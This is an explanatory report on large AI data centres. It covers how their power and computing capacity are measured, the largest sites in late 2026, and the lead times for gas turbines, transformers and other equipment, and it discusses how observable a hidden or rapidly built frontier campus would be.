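# Construction lead times and observability of large AI data centres

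## What a large AI data centre is made of and how its size is measured

A large AI data centre is a group of buildings full of specialised chips that companies use to train artificial intelligence systems and run them for customers. The biggest draw as much electricity as a large city and cost tens of billions of dollars, and some of their equipment takes years to arrive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of these sites, counts buildings as one data centre if they have the same operator or hardware owner and are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart).

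Governments have reason to care about large AI data centres because training the most capable AI models takes an enormous amount of computing, and companies still mostly do it in one place. A *frontier campus* is a site, or a set of adjoining sites run as one, large enough to train such models. Anyone who wanted to restrict or track AI development would probably start by looking for frontier campuses.

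### From the power line to the chip

Electricity comes from the public grid, from generators on or beside the site, or very often from both. OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, the first of its Stargate data centres, was designed to start on its own gas turbines and add a grid connection later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, started on gas turbines that its owner, SpaceX's AI business (formerly xAI), put just across the state line in Mississippi. The local public utility connected the site to its grid only in late 2026, as Skidmore (2026) reports in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*. Developers of the largest campuses proposed in the first half of 2026 plan to generate all their power themselves, according to the data-centre research firm Uptime Intelligence (2026).

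Grid power arrives at high voltage, which reduces energy loss over long lines but is too high for computers to use. A substation on or near the campus lowers the voltage with large transformers. The switchgear beside them consists of breakers and switches that route current between circuits and cut off a faulty one. Smaller transformers near each building lower the voltage again before the power goes indoors. A gas plant that feeds the high-voltage network needs a step-up transformer to raise its generator's voltage to that of the network.

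This equipment is inexpensive compared with the whole data centre. SpaceX is paying $35 million for a 150 MW substation in Memphis, according to a Russian news report, *Colossus 2 набирает мощность* (2026). This is well under 1% of the cost of a data centre of the same power, but delays in delivering such equipment matter so much because the chips are useless until the substation works.

Batteries and diesel generators supply power when the main supply is interrupted. The plans for one of the Amazon sites built for the AI company Anthropic include 238 emergency diesel generators. Epoch AI notes that American air-pollution rules largely limit diesel generators to emergencies, because a gigawatt of them could reach the threshold for major permitting requirements within hours of running.

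Inside the buildings, the power goes to racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. A current standard Nvidia rack, the NVL72, holds 72 AI chips along with ordinary processors, memory and networking. It draws over 100 kilowatts (kW) and takes up about half a square metre of floor. A rack in a data centre that does other work commonly draws about 10 kW. Builders pack the AI chips this tightly so that the chips can exchange data quickly.

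### Getting the heat out

Practically all of that electricity becomes heat, which at 100 kW a rack is hard to remove with fans alone. In most new sites, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips, picks up the heat and passes it to a separate loop of water, which carries it out of the computer rooms. The heat then commonly goes to either an air-cooled chiller or a water-cooled chiller paired with a cooling tower. An air-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator, with large fans blowing outside air over its coils. In a cooling tower, some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it. The system with a tower uses much more water but somewhat less electricity than an air-cooled chiller.

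The last stage of cooling has to sit outdoors, and the equipment is big. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the towers' combined capacity at about 210 MW. An early phase of Colossus 2 had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for roughly 200 MW.

Amazon is a significant exception. Many of its data centres cool the equipment directly with air and have no obvious fans or towers outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as racks grow denser, and that may well be right, but its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes a site in Indiana that has no external cooling plant and is the second largest in the database by power.

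### Four meanings of "megawatt"

A company that announces a "one-gigawatt data centre" could mean several different things. The quantities nest inside one another, and Epoch AI has estimated the steps between them for Nvidia's GB200 generation of hardware at peak operation:

- *Chip power* is what the AI chips alone draw.
- *Server power* adds the processors, memory and networking in the same machines, and comes to 1.53 times chip power.
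- *IT power* is the electrical power available to all the computing equipment, including the switches that link servers together. It is 1.14 times server power.
- *Facility power* is IT power plus cooling, conversion losses, lighting and everything else on the site.

The ratio of facility power capacity to IT power capacity is the *peak PUE* (peak power usage effectiveness). Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a site. The more familiar PUE is an average over a period, and is usually lower than the peak because cooling demand rises on hot afternoons. Google's average was 1.09 in 2025. Multiplying the factors together, with a peak PUE of 1.4, gives 2.44 watts of site power for every watt that reaches an AI chip, so the chips account for about 41% of the total.

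Newer chips do more computation per watt, so power is a poor guide to computing capacity. The usual unit of capacity is the *H100-equivalent* (H100e), the peak 8-bit performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. One H100e is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Nvidia's data sheets normally show double this figure, on the assumption that the chip can skip certain zeros in the calculation, so Epoch halves the published figures. Epoch chose 8-bit arithmetic because, as far as it knows, most frontier training uses it.

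For example, the first cluster at Colossus 2, which came online around October 2025, has about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power", according to a SpaceX stock-market filing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes "compute power" to mean server power.

- IT power: 210 MW × 1.14 = 239 MW
- IT power per chip, with its share of servers and network: 239 MW ÷ 110,000 = 2.17 kW
- Facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4: 239 MW × 1.4 = 335 MW
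- Computing capacity, at about 2.53 H100e per chip: 110,000 × 2.53 = 278,000 H100e

An outside observer usually has to go the other way, starting from an estimate of IT power:

chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including server and network overheads

Stargate Abilene, for example, had 824 MW of IT power at the start of November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Dividing by 2.17 kW per chip gives about 380,000 chips, or 960,000 H100e. This is within 6% of Epoch's own estimate of 1,019,000 H100e, which allows for the newer chips in some of the buildings. The calculated facility power is about 1.15 GW, close to the 1.2 GW that the developer, Crusoe, had planned for the campus.

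The same shortcut fails badly when the chips aren't Nvidia's. Based on the Nvidia figures, New Carlisle's 1,037 MW of IT power would correspond to 1.2 million H100e, but the site has about 818,000 because Amazon fills it with its own Trainium2 chips. At Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, which runs the company's Ascend chips, Epoch AI estimates 170 MW and 81,000 H100e, well under half of what the formula would give. An observer who can measure a site's power but doesn't know whose chips it uses could easily misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of two.

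### The largest sites in late 2026

The five largest data centres by IT power in Epoch AI's database are all in the United States. The last column shows computing capacity divided by power.

| Site | Main user or owner | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic, Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
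| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI, Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The 99 sites in the database have a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. That facility power is nearly twice New York City's peak demand, although average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

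These numbers are less exact than they look. About 80% of the time, an Epoch estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Colossus 2 means a range of roughly 890 to 1,740 MW. The ranking is not very stable either. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW.

Owners' announcements are a worse guide to size. When Colossus 2 opened in January 2026, Musk spoke of a gigawatt, but satellite images showed cooling for only about 350 MW, according to *Spam и Gun Range* from the Russian trade outlet ServerNews. By December he was claiming more than 1 GW of IT capacity for the company's whole Memphis-area cluster, though Skidmore cautions that nobody outside the company knows how much of it is switched on. Press coverage tends to give one number for installed, powered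 and planned chips.

In January 2019, the AI supercomputer with the largest power capacity was Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, at 13 MW, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. By mid-2025 it was the original Colossus, at 280 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for IT power at a single site has doubled about every 10 months, and the record for computing capacity about every 7. These rates imply that computing capacity per watt at the record-holding sites rises by roughly 40% a year.

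The 7-month figure is based on only ten record-holding data centres. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data to simulate its measurement errors, its estimates of annual growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold, with a central estimate of 3.3-fold. In June, Epoch expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. The largest campus under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028.

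The definition of a frontier campus therefore has to change as the largest campuses grow. In late 2026 it means around a gigawatt of IT power. A hidden 100 MW site would have been among the largest in the world in mid-2024, but would now have less than a tenth of the power of the largest campus.

### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre's capital cost is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networking account for $26 billion, and the other $12 billion covers buildings, land, cooling and electrical plant, and utility works. At this rate, Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion.

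*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave Epoch's earlier figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The newer figure is lower mainly because it is per gigawatt of IT power, not because prices fell. The factor of 1.14 between server power and IT power accounts for nearly all the difference. Per gigawatt of facility power, the cost is typically about $30 billion.

Epoch applies the same cost rate to every site, regardless of hardware or local labour market, so its total for each campus is rough. The split between computing equipment and construction is probably more useful. About two thirds of the money goes on computing equipment, which comes from a handful of suppliers, and the third spent on construction is still more than most national infrastructure projects cost. A government that wanted to hide a frontier campus would have to hide this spending as well as the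 buildings.

### A secret build and a fast one

In this report, a *haven* is a jurisdiction that hosts AI development that other states restrict or would want to restrict. People who worry about havens tend to conflate two fears. One is that a frontier campus could exist without anyone outside knowing. The other is that everyone could watch one being built and still be too late to act.

Whether a data centre can be kept secret depends on its *signatures*, the traces outsiders can observe, such as heat, fans, permits or electricity demand. Epoch AI thinks a gigawatt site is very hard to hide, mainly because of the cooling equipment, so it finds the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project somewhat inapt. Its database is incomplete, however, which is a reason for some caution. As of December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range from 30% to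 79%. Much of the remainder is presumably in smaller data centres that nobody is trying to conceal, since sites under 100 MW are harder to find and Epoch AI looks for the largest first. But the database concentrates on the United States, and Epoch AI concedes that it may have missed a large facility outside the country, which is where a haven would be.

How quickly a large AI data centre can be built depends on how long turbines, transformers, chips and grid connections take to obtain, and how much a determined builder can shorten the wait. Among the sites that Epoch AI was tracking in late 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, based partly on projected dates. A haven could build openly and still succeed if it finished before other states agreed on a response.

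The response depends on *warning time*, the interval between the recognition of a site as a large AI data centre and the start of its operation at scale. It can be much shorter than the construction time. At Colossus 2, workers began clearing land next to an existing building at the end of February 2025, and the first 239 MW were running by about 19 October. Observers had most of those eight months because xAI made no secret of the project. If the company had said nothing, and analysts had recognised the site only from the satellite image of 8 September, in which Epoch AI counted the 121 chillers, they would have had six weeks before the first cluster was running and about nine months before the site reached 946 MW. A builder in a haven might therefore need to hide a campus's purpose only until the cooling plant arrived, because by then most of the time that other states had to react to the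 first phase would be gone.

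## Gas turbines and other on-site power: how long delivery takes

A campus that can't get enough electricity from the grid needs its own power plant, and at gigawatt scale that plant usually burns natural gas. Large gas turbines do this most efficiently, but one ordered in late 2026 would probably not arrive until about 2031. Smaller generators can arrive years sooner, but a campus needs dozens or hundreds of them, and most burn noticeably more fuel for the same electricity.

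### How a heavy-duty turbine is made

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through rows of blades that turn a shaft. Power stations use heavy-duty turbines, also called large-frame turbines, which weigh hundreds of tonnes. Makers call their newest and biggest designs H-class and J-class. A turbine running alone (simple cycle) turns about 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust also boils water for a steam turbine, which raises efficiency above 60%.

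In the most advanced gas turbines, the gas reaches the first blades at around 1,600 °C, which is above the blades' melting point. Air flowing through narrow channels inside the blades cools them, and a ceramic coating insulates the outside. A foundry casts each blade by pouring a nickel alloy into a ceramic mould and closely controlling how it cools, so that blades for the hottest positions can solidify as a single crystal. Specialists then drill, machine and coat the blade. A turbine needs hundreds of blades, along with a heavy forged rotor that the maker has to assemble and balance.

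Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), thinks the manufacturing system rather than turbine technology limits output. The industry needs more castings, factory space, assembly capacity and skilled workers. He also warns that bringing in new suppliers of castings and coatings too quickly could create long-term problems with quality and component life. Testing is also slow. Mitsubishi Power runs its turbines for at least 8,000 hours, about 11 months, at its own grid-connected test plant, and certifies new manufacturing methods as well as new machines.

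Three companies dominate the market for power-station turbines: GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany (which will gradually take the name Omterra from January 2027) and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan. China also builds large turbines, some under licence from these firms. The last big American turbine boom, during the dot-com era, collapsed and left the industry with too many factories, which is probably partly why the makers are careful about building new ones.

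Turbine manufacturers are expanding production. GE Vernova (2025) told investors that it would reach an annual rate of 20 GW by the third quarter of 2026. It also plans to reach 30 GW a year in 2030, although one analyst expects this to depend on firm orders (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). Siemens Energy expected to deliver 15 to 16 GW in 2026 and has added capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines since 2025, with another 15 to come.

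Mitsubishi's target seems to have slipped. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the company aimed to double its capacity within two years. 凤凰网's *三菱重工：美国AI数据中心需求拉动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026), a Chinese account of a Nikkei Asia interview, reported that the company planned to double its large-turbine capacity from its fiscal 2024 level by fiscal 2030. The investment is a little over 100 billion yen ($635 million), less than 2% of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. AI companies could have paid that already, which suggests that money isn't the main obstacle.

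### Reservations and firm orders

A customer who isn't ready to buy a turbine can pay for a *slot reservation*, which holds a future place in the production schedule while the customer arranges permits, finance and a design. Siemens Energy's customers take six to twelve months on average to go from reservation to firm order, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026).

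Siemens Energy's *Earnings release Q4 FY 2025* attributes a sharp increase in the gas division's cash flow mainly to customers' advance payments, including reservation fees. The company expects to benefit from rising prices when it turns reservations into orders, so a reservation doesn't protect the customer from price increases. At GE Vernova, prices in reservation agreements were 10 to 20 percentage points above those in the existing backlog in early 2026, according to Reportify's *GE Vernova Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*.

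Reservations make up more than half of GE Vernova's gas turbine queue. In the last quarter of 2025, firm orders rose from 33 to 40 GW and reservations from 29 to 43 GW, according to the company's chief executive (MarketBeat, 2026). By the end of March 2026, it had 44 GW of firm orders and 56 GW of reservations (GE Vernova, 2026). It had signed agreements for 21 GW in those three months, but firm orders grew by only 4 GW.

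Some of these reservations may never become power plants. EPRI declines to estimate a shortage of turbines because buyers' intentions are often unclear, and Noble notes that some buyers are planning for contingencies. A builder that orders late might therefore get an earlier slot if other customers gave theirs up, but could hardly rely on this when planning a campus.

### The order books in late 2026

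According to Noble, worldwide orders rose from 399 turbines (58.2 GW) in 2024 to 846 turbines (100.3 GW) in 2025. The number of turbines more than doubled while capacity rose by 72%, because small machines made up a growing share. Turbines under 100 MW were 70% of the units ordered in 2025. H-class and J-class machines were only 14% of the units but more than half of the capacity, averaging over 420 MW each.

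Demand has stayed high. In September, the head of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' American business expected 2026 orders to match or exceed those of 2025. Siemens Energy has raised its forecast for the coming years from 90–100 GW to 110–120 GW a year.

| Maker | Order book, mid-2026 | What it counts | Deliveries on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW | Firm orders and reservations | 2031 |
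| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | Firm orders | About three years ahead |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW | Large-frame turbines | 2031–34 |

GE Vernova's order book looks much bigger than Siemens Energy's mainly because it includes reservations. At the end of March, Siemens Energy had about 60 GW of firm orders, compared with GE Vernova's 44 GW. Siemens Energy then booked 15 GW and shipped 6 GW, which brought its firm orders to about 69 GW. It expected its orders and reservations together to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of September.

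The Mitsubishi figure comes from *Mitsubishi's large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW* (Penrod, 2026). Jaffe repeats it but also gives 32 GW for the company's turbine backlog, up from 23 GW in 2025, so the total is best treated as approximate. Mitsubishi took only ten large-frame orders in the first quarter of its fiscal year, four from the United States and six for Japan.

In July, GE Vernova (2026) reported that in three months it had signed 20 GW of orders and reservations and shipped 3 GW. Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that the company was by then taking reservations for 2031, and Strazik said that more than half of that year was already under contract. In January the company had expected to end 2026 with about 100 GW under contract, and it reached that level in March. By late October it expected at least 130 GW, according to Asianet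 Newsable's *GE Vernova To Acquire Trench Group For $9B, Raises 2026 Guidance*.

Siemens Energy's November results showed no sign of a slowdown in orders. Its gas division took €32.8 billion of orders in the fiscal year to September, 45.9% more than the year before, according to a Turkish report, *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı*.

AI companies hold a fairly small part of this queue directly. In April, about 80% of the gigawatts GE Vernova had under contract were with what it calls traditional customers. Utilities and independent power producers placed 94% of Mitsubishi's new orders in 2024 and 2025, according to *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities* (Penrod, 2026). Some of that power will still reach data centres through the grid.

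If a haven's government controls the national utility, it could assign turbines already on order to a campus, which would then wait only for the rest of the delivery period. This could matter more to a haven than the length of the queue. To outsiders, the order would look like one for an ordinary power station. Saudi Arabia has ordered more gas turbines than any country except the United States, according to Javier Cavada, Mitsubishi Power's head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026).

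### Why quoted waits differ so much

Published waits for a large turbine range from about three years to more than seven. Much of this variation is between manufacturers. Siemens Energy's customers wait about three years, while Cavada says the wait has grown from two years just after the pandemic to five or more. Mitsubishi has contracts to deliver turbines in 2031–34, roughly five to eight years ahead.

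Delivery time also depends on the turbine's size. Noble gives more than five years from order to delivery for large turbines and 18 to 36 months for smaller ones. The shorter range doesn't hold for every manufacturer. The chairman of Kawasaki Heavy Industries told Nikkei Asia that the company's orders for small and medium-sized turbines stretched about five years ahead.

Some quoted waits end when the turbine arrives and others when it starts generating electricity. Noble says that an average turbine ordered now wouldn't begin operating until 2031. After delivery, a crew has to install the turbine, connect it to fuel and transformers, and test it. A simple-cycle plant can be ready within months, but a combined-cycle plant also needs a boiler and steam turbine and usually takes longer. Builders can prepare the site while waiting for the turbine, so some of the construction time overlaps with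 the wait for delivery.

A customer's place in the queue can affect delivery time more than any of this. A customer who reserved a 2028 slot several years ago will receive a turbine that year, while a new customer ordering the same model from the same factory may have to wait until 2031.

Dividing a turbine maker's order book by its annual output, as analysts sometimes do, overstates the wait for a new order, because output is growing and some customers ask for delivery later than the first free slot. This method gives 5.8 years for GE Vernova (116 ÷ 20) and 4.5 years for Siemens Energy (69 ÷ 15.5), whose customers are told to expect three years.

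### What the price per kilowatt covers

Noble reports that average gas turbine prices rose from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months, but his figure is more likely the cost of a completed plant. Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* quotes an investor who puts the cost of building an entire gas plant at over $3,000 per kilowatt, up from about $1,000 a decade ago. A plant also needs land, foundations, transformers, pipework and labour, so the turbine alone can't cost about the same. Mitsubishi's contract prices for turbines also rose by only about 20% in a year, compared with the 50% in six months that Noble reports.

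A campus with 1 GW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4 needs 1.4 GW of generation, which costs $4.2 billion at $3,000 per kilowatt. The rest of the campus would cost around $38 billion. A year's delay in getting power would leave tens of billions of dollars of chips and buildings idle, so it can make sense to pay well over the normal price for an earlier turbine. Siemens Energy's head of investor relations says speed is now "more critical than efficiency" to customers, especially in data-centre projects.

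### Quicker substitutes

A builder who can't wait for a large turbine can combine many smaller sources. Some builders use them only as *bridging power*, temporary on-site power that runs until the permanent supply is ready. The figures below are typical for each technology, and individual models can fall outside them. Burning natural gas releases about 202 kg of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of heat, so emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity are:

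CO₂ = 202 kg ÷ efficiency

| Power source | Typical unit | Efficiency | CO₂ per MWh | What the wait depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large turbine in combined cycle | 450–850 MW | 60–64% | 320–340 kg | Factory slot, typically three to eight years ahead |
| Aircraft-derived turbine | 30–100 MW | 37–43% | 470–550 kg | Factory slot; 18–36 months for smaller turbines in general |
| Piston engine | 2–19 MW | 42–50% | 400–480 kg | Engine factory's own queue |
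| Fuel cell | About 0.3 MW | 50–60% | 340–400 kg | Fuel-cell factory's output |
| Rented mobile turbine | 5–35 MW | 30–38% | 530–670 kg | Whether a rental company has one free |
| Second-hand plant | Any size | Depends on model | Depends on model | Finding, moving and overhauling it |
| Solar with batteries | Any size | No fuel | None on site | Land, equipment and construction |

Aeroderivatives are gas turbines adapted from aircraft jet engines. They are light, start within minutes and can often arrive nearly assembled. But because they need turbine blades, they use some of the same scarce castings and coatings as large turbines.

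Piston engines avoid that bottleneck. They also stay efficient when a site needs only part of its full power, because the operator can switch some off and run the rest near their best output. Some unburned methane escapes in their exhaust, so counting only carbon dioxide understates their effect on the climate. Engines and turbines both produce nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog, unless the operator adds controls. Fuel cells produce hardly any, because they make electricity from gas without burning it, but they are expensive and lose efficiency as they age.

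Rental can be the fastest choice because the machines already exist and come on trailers, but a gigawatt campus would need a large part of the world's available fleet. Second-hand turbines are also already built, so buying them can save years. They are older, often dirtier, and sometimes built for a different grid frequency.

Solar power needs no fuel, but it takes up a lot of land. Suppose a campus with 1.4 GW of capacity draws 1 GW on average, which is within the usual 60–80%. In a sunny place where panels average about 25% of their maximum output over a year, it would need 4 GW of panels. At 2 hectares per megawatt, they would cover 80 km², more than the land area of Manhattan. To cover 14 hours without useful sun, batteries would have to store 14 GWh, plus extra for losses and cloudy days. Most builders would keep gas generators as well.

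Noise and pollution are also drawbacks of generators close to homes. Siemens Energy's chief executive has questioned whether generating power this way makes sense at some of the installations now under construction, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Extremer Gewinnsprung bei Siemens Energy*. Such plants would face fewer legal obstacles in a haven with weak environmental rules.

Eisaku Ito, chief executive of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, expects the cost of off-grid power to push data centres back to utilities. He sells mostly to utilities, so he has an interest in that outcome, but efficiency figures partly support his prediction. A simple-cycle plant at 38% efficiency burns about 60% more gas per unit of electricity than a combined-cycle plant at 62%. A year or two of high fuel bills may still be worthwhile for a builder racing to train a model.

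### How many small units a campus needs

A campus with 1 GW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4 needs 1,400 MW of generation at its busiest. With 35 MW aeroderivatives:

1,400 MW ÷ 35 MW = 40 units

That leaves no margin for repairs or maintenance. Suppose that each unit is available 95% of the time and that units fail independently. The chance that at least *n* of *N* installed units are available is then:

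P = Σ C(*N*, *k*) × 0.95ᵏ × 0.05ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *n* to *N*

Here C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* units from *N*. The table gives the smallest installation for which P is at least 99.9%, which means the campus would be short of power for at most about nine hours a year.

| Unit size | Units needed at peak | Units installed, with spares | Installed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
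| 400 MW large turbine | 4 | 7 | 2,800 MW |
| 35 MW aeroderivative | 40 | 48 | 1,680 MW |
| 16 MW small turbine | 88 | 101 | 1,616 MW |
| 4 MW piston engine | 350 | about 385 | about 1,540 MW |

If a campus with no grid connection used 400 MW turbines, it would need twice as much capacity as its peak demand, and the sudden failure of one turbine would remove more than a quarter of its power. The extra capacity needed is 20% with aeroderivative turbines and about 10% with small engines. Large turbines are therefore better suited to a grid, where hundreds of other power stations can cover for a broken one.

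The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because some failures, such as a gas pipeline outage, would stop every unit at once, including the spares. But operators can do better than the table shows by scheduling maintenance for cool months or slowing the chips down for a few hours. With 42 or 43 aeroderivative turbines, the campus would probably run most of the time, and a builder in a hurry might accept that.

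Even an order for 48 aeroderivatives would be conspicuous, because GE Vernova took orders for 61 from all its customers in the second quarter of 2026. A builder who wanted to avoid attention could mix turbines, engines and second-hand machines from several suppliers, but the plant would be harder to run and maintain.

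## Transformers, switchgear and cooling plant: how long delivery takes

A campus with its own power station or a grid connection still needs transformers and switchgear to use the power, and cooling plant to remove the heat. In the United States and Europe, a large transformer usually takes two to three years to arrive, nearly as long as a gas turbine from the quickest of the big makers. Large diesel generators take about two years, while chillers and ordinary switchgear usually arrive within a year.

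### What a large transformer does

A transformer has two coils of copper wire around a shared steel core. Alternating current in one coil magnetises the core back and forth, and the changing magnetism produces a voltage in the other coil. The two voltages are in the same ratio as the numbers of turns:

V₂ ÷ V₁ = N₂ ÷ N₁

A transformer with ten times as many turns on its output coil as on its input coil raises the voltage tenfold and cuts the current to a tenth. The lower current reduces losses, because the heat lost in a power line rises with the square of the current. Sending 1.4 GW down a three-phase line at 345 kV takes about 2,300 amps in each conductor. At 34.5 kV it would take about 23,000 amps, and the same conductors would lose 100 times as much energy.

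A transformer's rating, in megavolt-amperes (MVA), is slightly higher than the number of megawatts it can deliver. A campus with 1 GW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4 needs roughly 1,500 MVA, which five 300 MVA transformers could supply, plus a spare or two. The largest transformers weigh up to 450 tonnes, according to S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). The campus would also need about 500 smaller 3 MVA transformers beside the buildings.

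A campus powered by many small engines or turbines can sometimes do without the largest transformers, because it can carry power the short distance to its buildings at medium voltage. This is another advantage of small generators for a builder who needs to finish quickly.

Recent European contracts priced 50–100 MVA transformers at $30,000 to $35,000 per MVA, according to Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*, a summary of work by the research firm Rystad Energy. At that price, 1,500 MVA would cost around $50 million, a little over 0.1% of the campus's $38 billion, so a builder could pay double for early delivery with little effect on the total cost.

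### Why factories can't quickly make more

Manufacturers design most large transformers for a specific site in a specific network. Voltages, noise limits, the network operator's standards and the load limits of bridges on the delivery route can all differ from one order to the next. An executive at Hitachi Energy, the world's biggest transformer maker, says in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) that the time it takes to train engineers in this work is one constraint on expansion.

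A transformer's core is made of thin sheets of *grain-oriented electrical steel*, which steelmakers roll and heat so that its crystals line up and it magnetises easily in one direction. pv magazine reports that American production of this steel is limited, so manufacturers there depend heavily on imports. Copper wire of the right specification is also scarce.

Skilled workers then wind the copper into coils, guiding it by hand. The factory dries the insulation in an oven, lowers the assembly into a steel tank, fills the tank with oil and moves it to a test bay. There, engineers apply voltages well above the normal level, including pulses that imitate lightning. A factory has a limited number of bays for its biggest units, and a transformer that fails needs repair and then another turn in a bay.

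New factories are also delayed, because the most specialised machinery takes two to four years to obtain. Siemens Energy's first American factory for large transformers should start production in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy's new plant in Virginia in 2028, according to POWER's *Transformers in 2026*.

Manufacturers cut capacity during an earlier slump and are wary of building too much again. Andreas Schierenbeck, Hitachi Energy's chief executive, told S&P Global that the company expands only where orders or customer agreements already cover the output. Ben Boucher of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie told Channel Dive that some manufacturers worry the data-centre boom is a bubble.

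American demand for step-up transformers grew by 274% between 2019 and 2025, mainly because new wind and solar farms need them to feed the network, so data centres didn't cause most of the shortage. In *Mind the gap*, Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske also blame ageing equipment, storm damage and rising electricity use for the wider shortage of grid equipment. They expect the American shortfall in step-up transformers to shrink from over 700 units in 2025 to 140 by 2030, as support for renewables declines and new factories open.

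According to Rystad, the world's roughly 400 power transformer factories could produce 4,700 GVA in 2025. The campus's 1.5 GVA is about 0.03% of that. Only some of these factories can build the largest units, but the figure suggests that one buyer of this size wouldn't strain world supply, and that the bottleneck is access to suitable factories.

### The American waits, 2021 to 2026

Wood Mackenzie has tracked the American wait for several years. In Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times*, the average rises from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) continues the series by type of equipment, counting from the receipt of the order. Between the first and second quarters of 2025:

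- step-up transformers went from 148 to 143 weeks;
- power transformers went from 138 to 128 weeks;
- three-phase pad-mounted transformers, the kind that stand beside buildings, went from 30 to 46 weeks;
- switchgear went from 47 to 44 weeks.

If a manufacturer with little queue needs roughly 50 weeks to design, build and test a power transformer, most of the 128 weeks is spent waiting for a factory slot. A buyer who took over someone else's slot might save more than a year.

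These averages combine transformers of very different voltages, so they may well understate the wait for the largest. Hitachi Energy quoted up to 40 months in January 2026, and the accounting firm PwC put the upper end at four years. Rystad found that transformers over 100 MVA took more than 24 months to deliver in Europe and North America, and in some cases three to six years.

The average wait for transformers probably hasn't changed much since mid-2025. Boucher gives up to three years for large power transformers in 2026, and Rystad found that waits had largely stopped growing. *The Equipment Doesn’t Wait for the Approval*, a Simple Thread newsletter article, gives more than 160 weeks for substation transformers in 2026. But it also presents Wood Mackenzie's mid-2025 average of 128 weeks for power transformers as current, so its 160-week figure deserves some caution.

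Waits may start to fall in 2027. Factories added about 90 GVA of capacity in 2025, and Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) forecasts nearly 200 GVA more in 2026, but warns that buyers could suffer if new plants open late.

Nearly half of the data centres planned to open in the United States in 2026 faced delay or cancellation because of shortages of transformers, switchgear and batteries, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek report from April. Developers had planned to open 12 GW during the year, but only a third of it was under construction. Some of the rest was presumably waiting for permits, tenants or money rather than equipment.

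### Do buyers in Asia and the Gulf wait less?

Buyers can probably get transformers sooner if they order from China. JSHP Transformer, a Chinese manufacturer, has reportedly delivered medium-sized units to the United States in six months and large 765 kV units in a year, while some European and American factories were quoting three to six years. Rystad also lists Turkey, South Korea and India among the countries with spare capacity for export.

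Patrick Tarver, an American broker, goes further and denies that there is a shortage. He told POWER that he could deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class within 12 to 14 months of the customer approving the drawings. He thinks utilities wait longer because their approved-supplier lists exclude unfamiliar manufacturers. Tarver sells such transformers, so he has a financial interest in saying this, but JSHP's delivery times are similar. Utilities have legitimate reasons for those lists, including testing standards, cybersecurity and domestic-content rules.

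American buyers are already buying more transformers from China despite tariffs. The United States imported more than 8,000 high-power transformers from China in 2025, up from fewer than 1,500 in 2022, according to Wood Mackenzie data cited by InfoCom. When American utility executives visited one Chinese factory in January, half the transformers there were bound for the United States.

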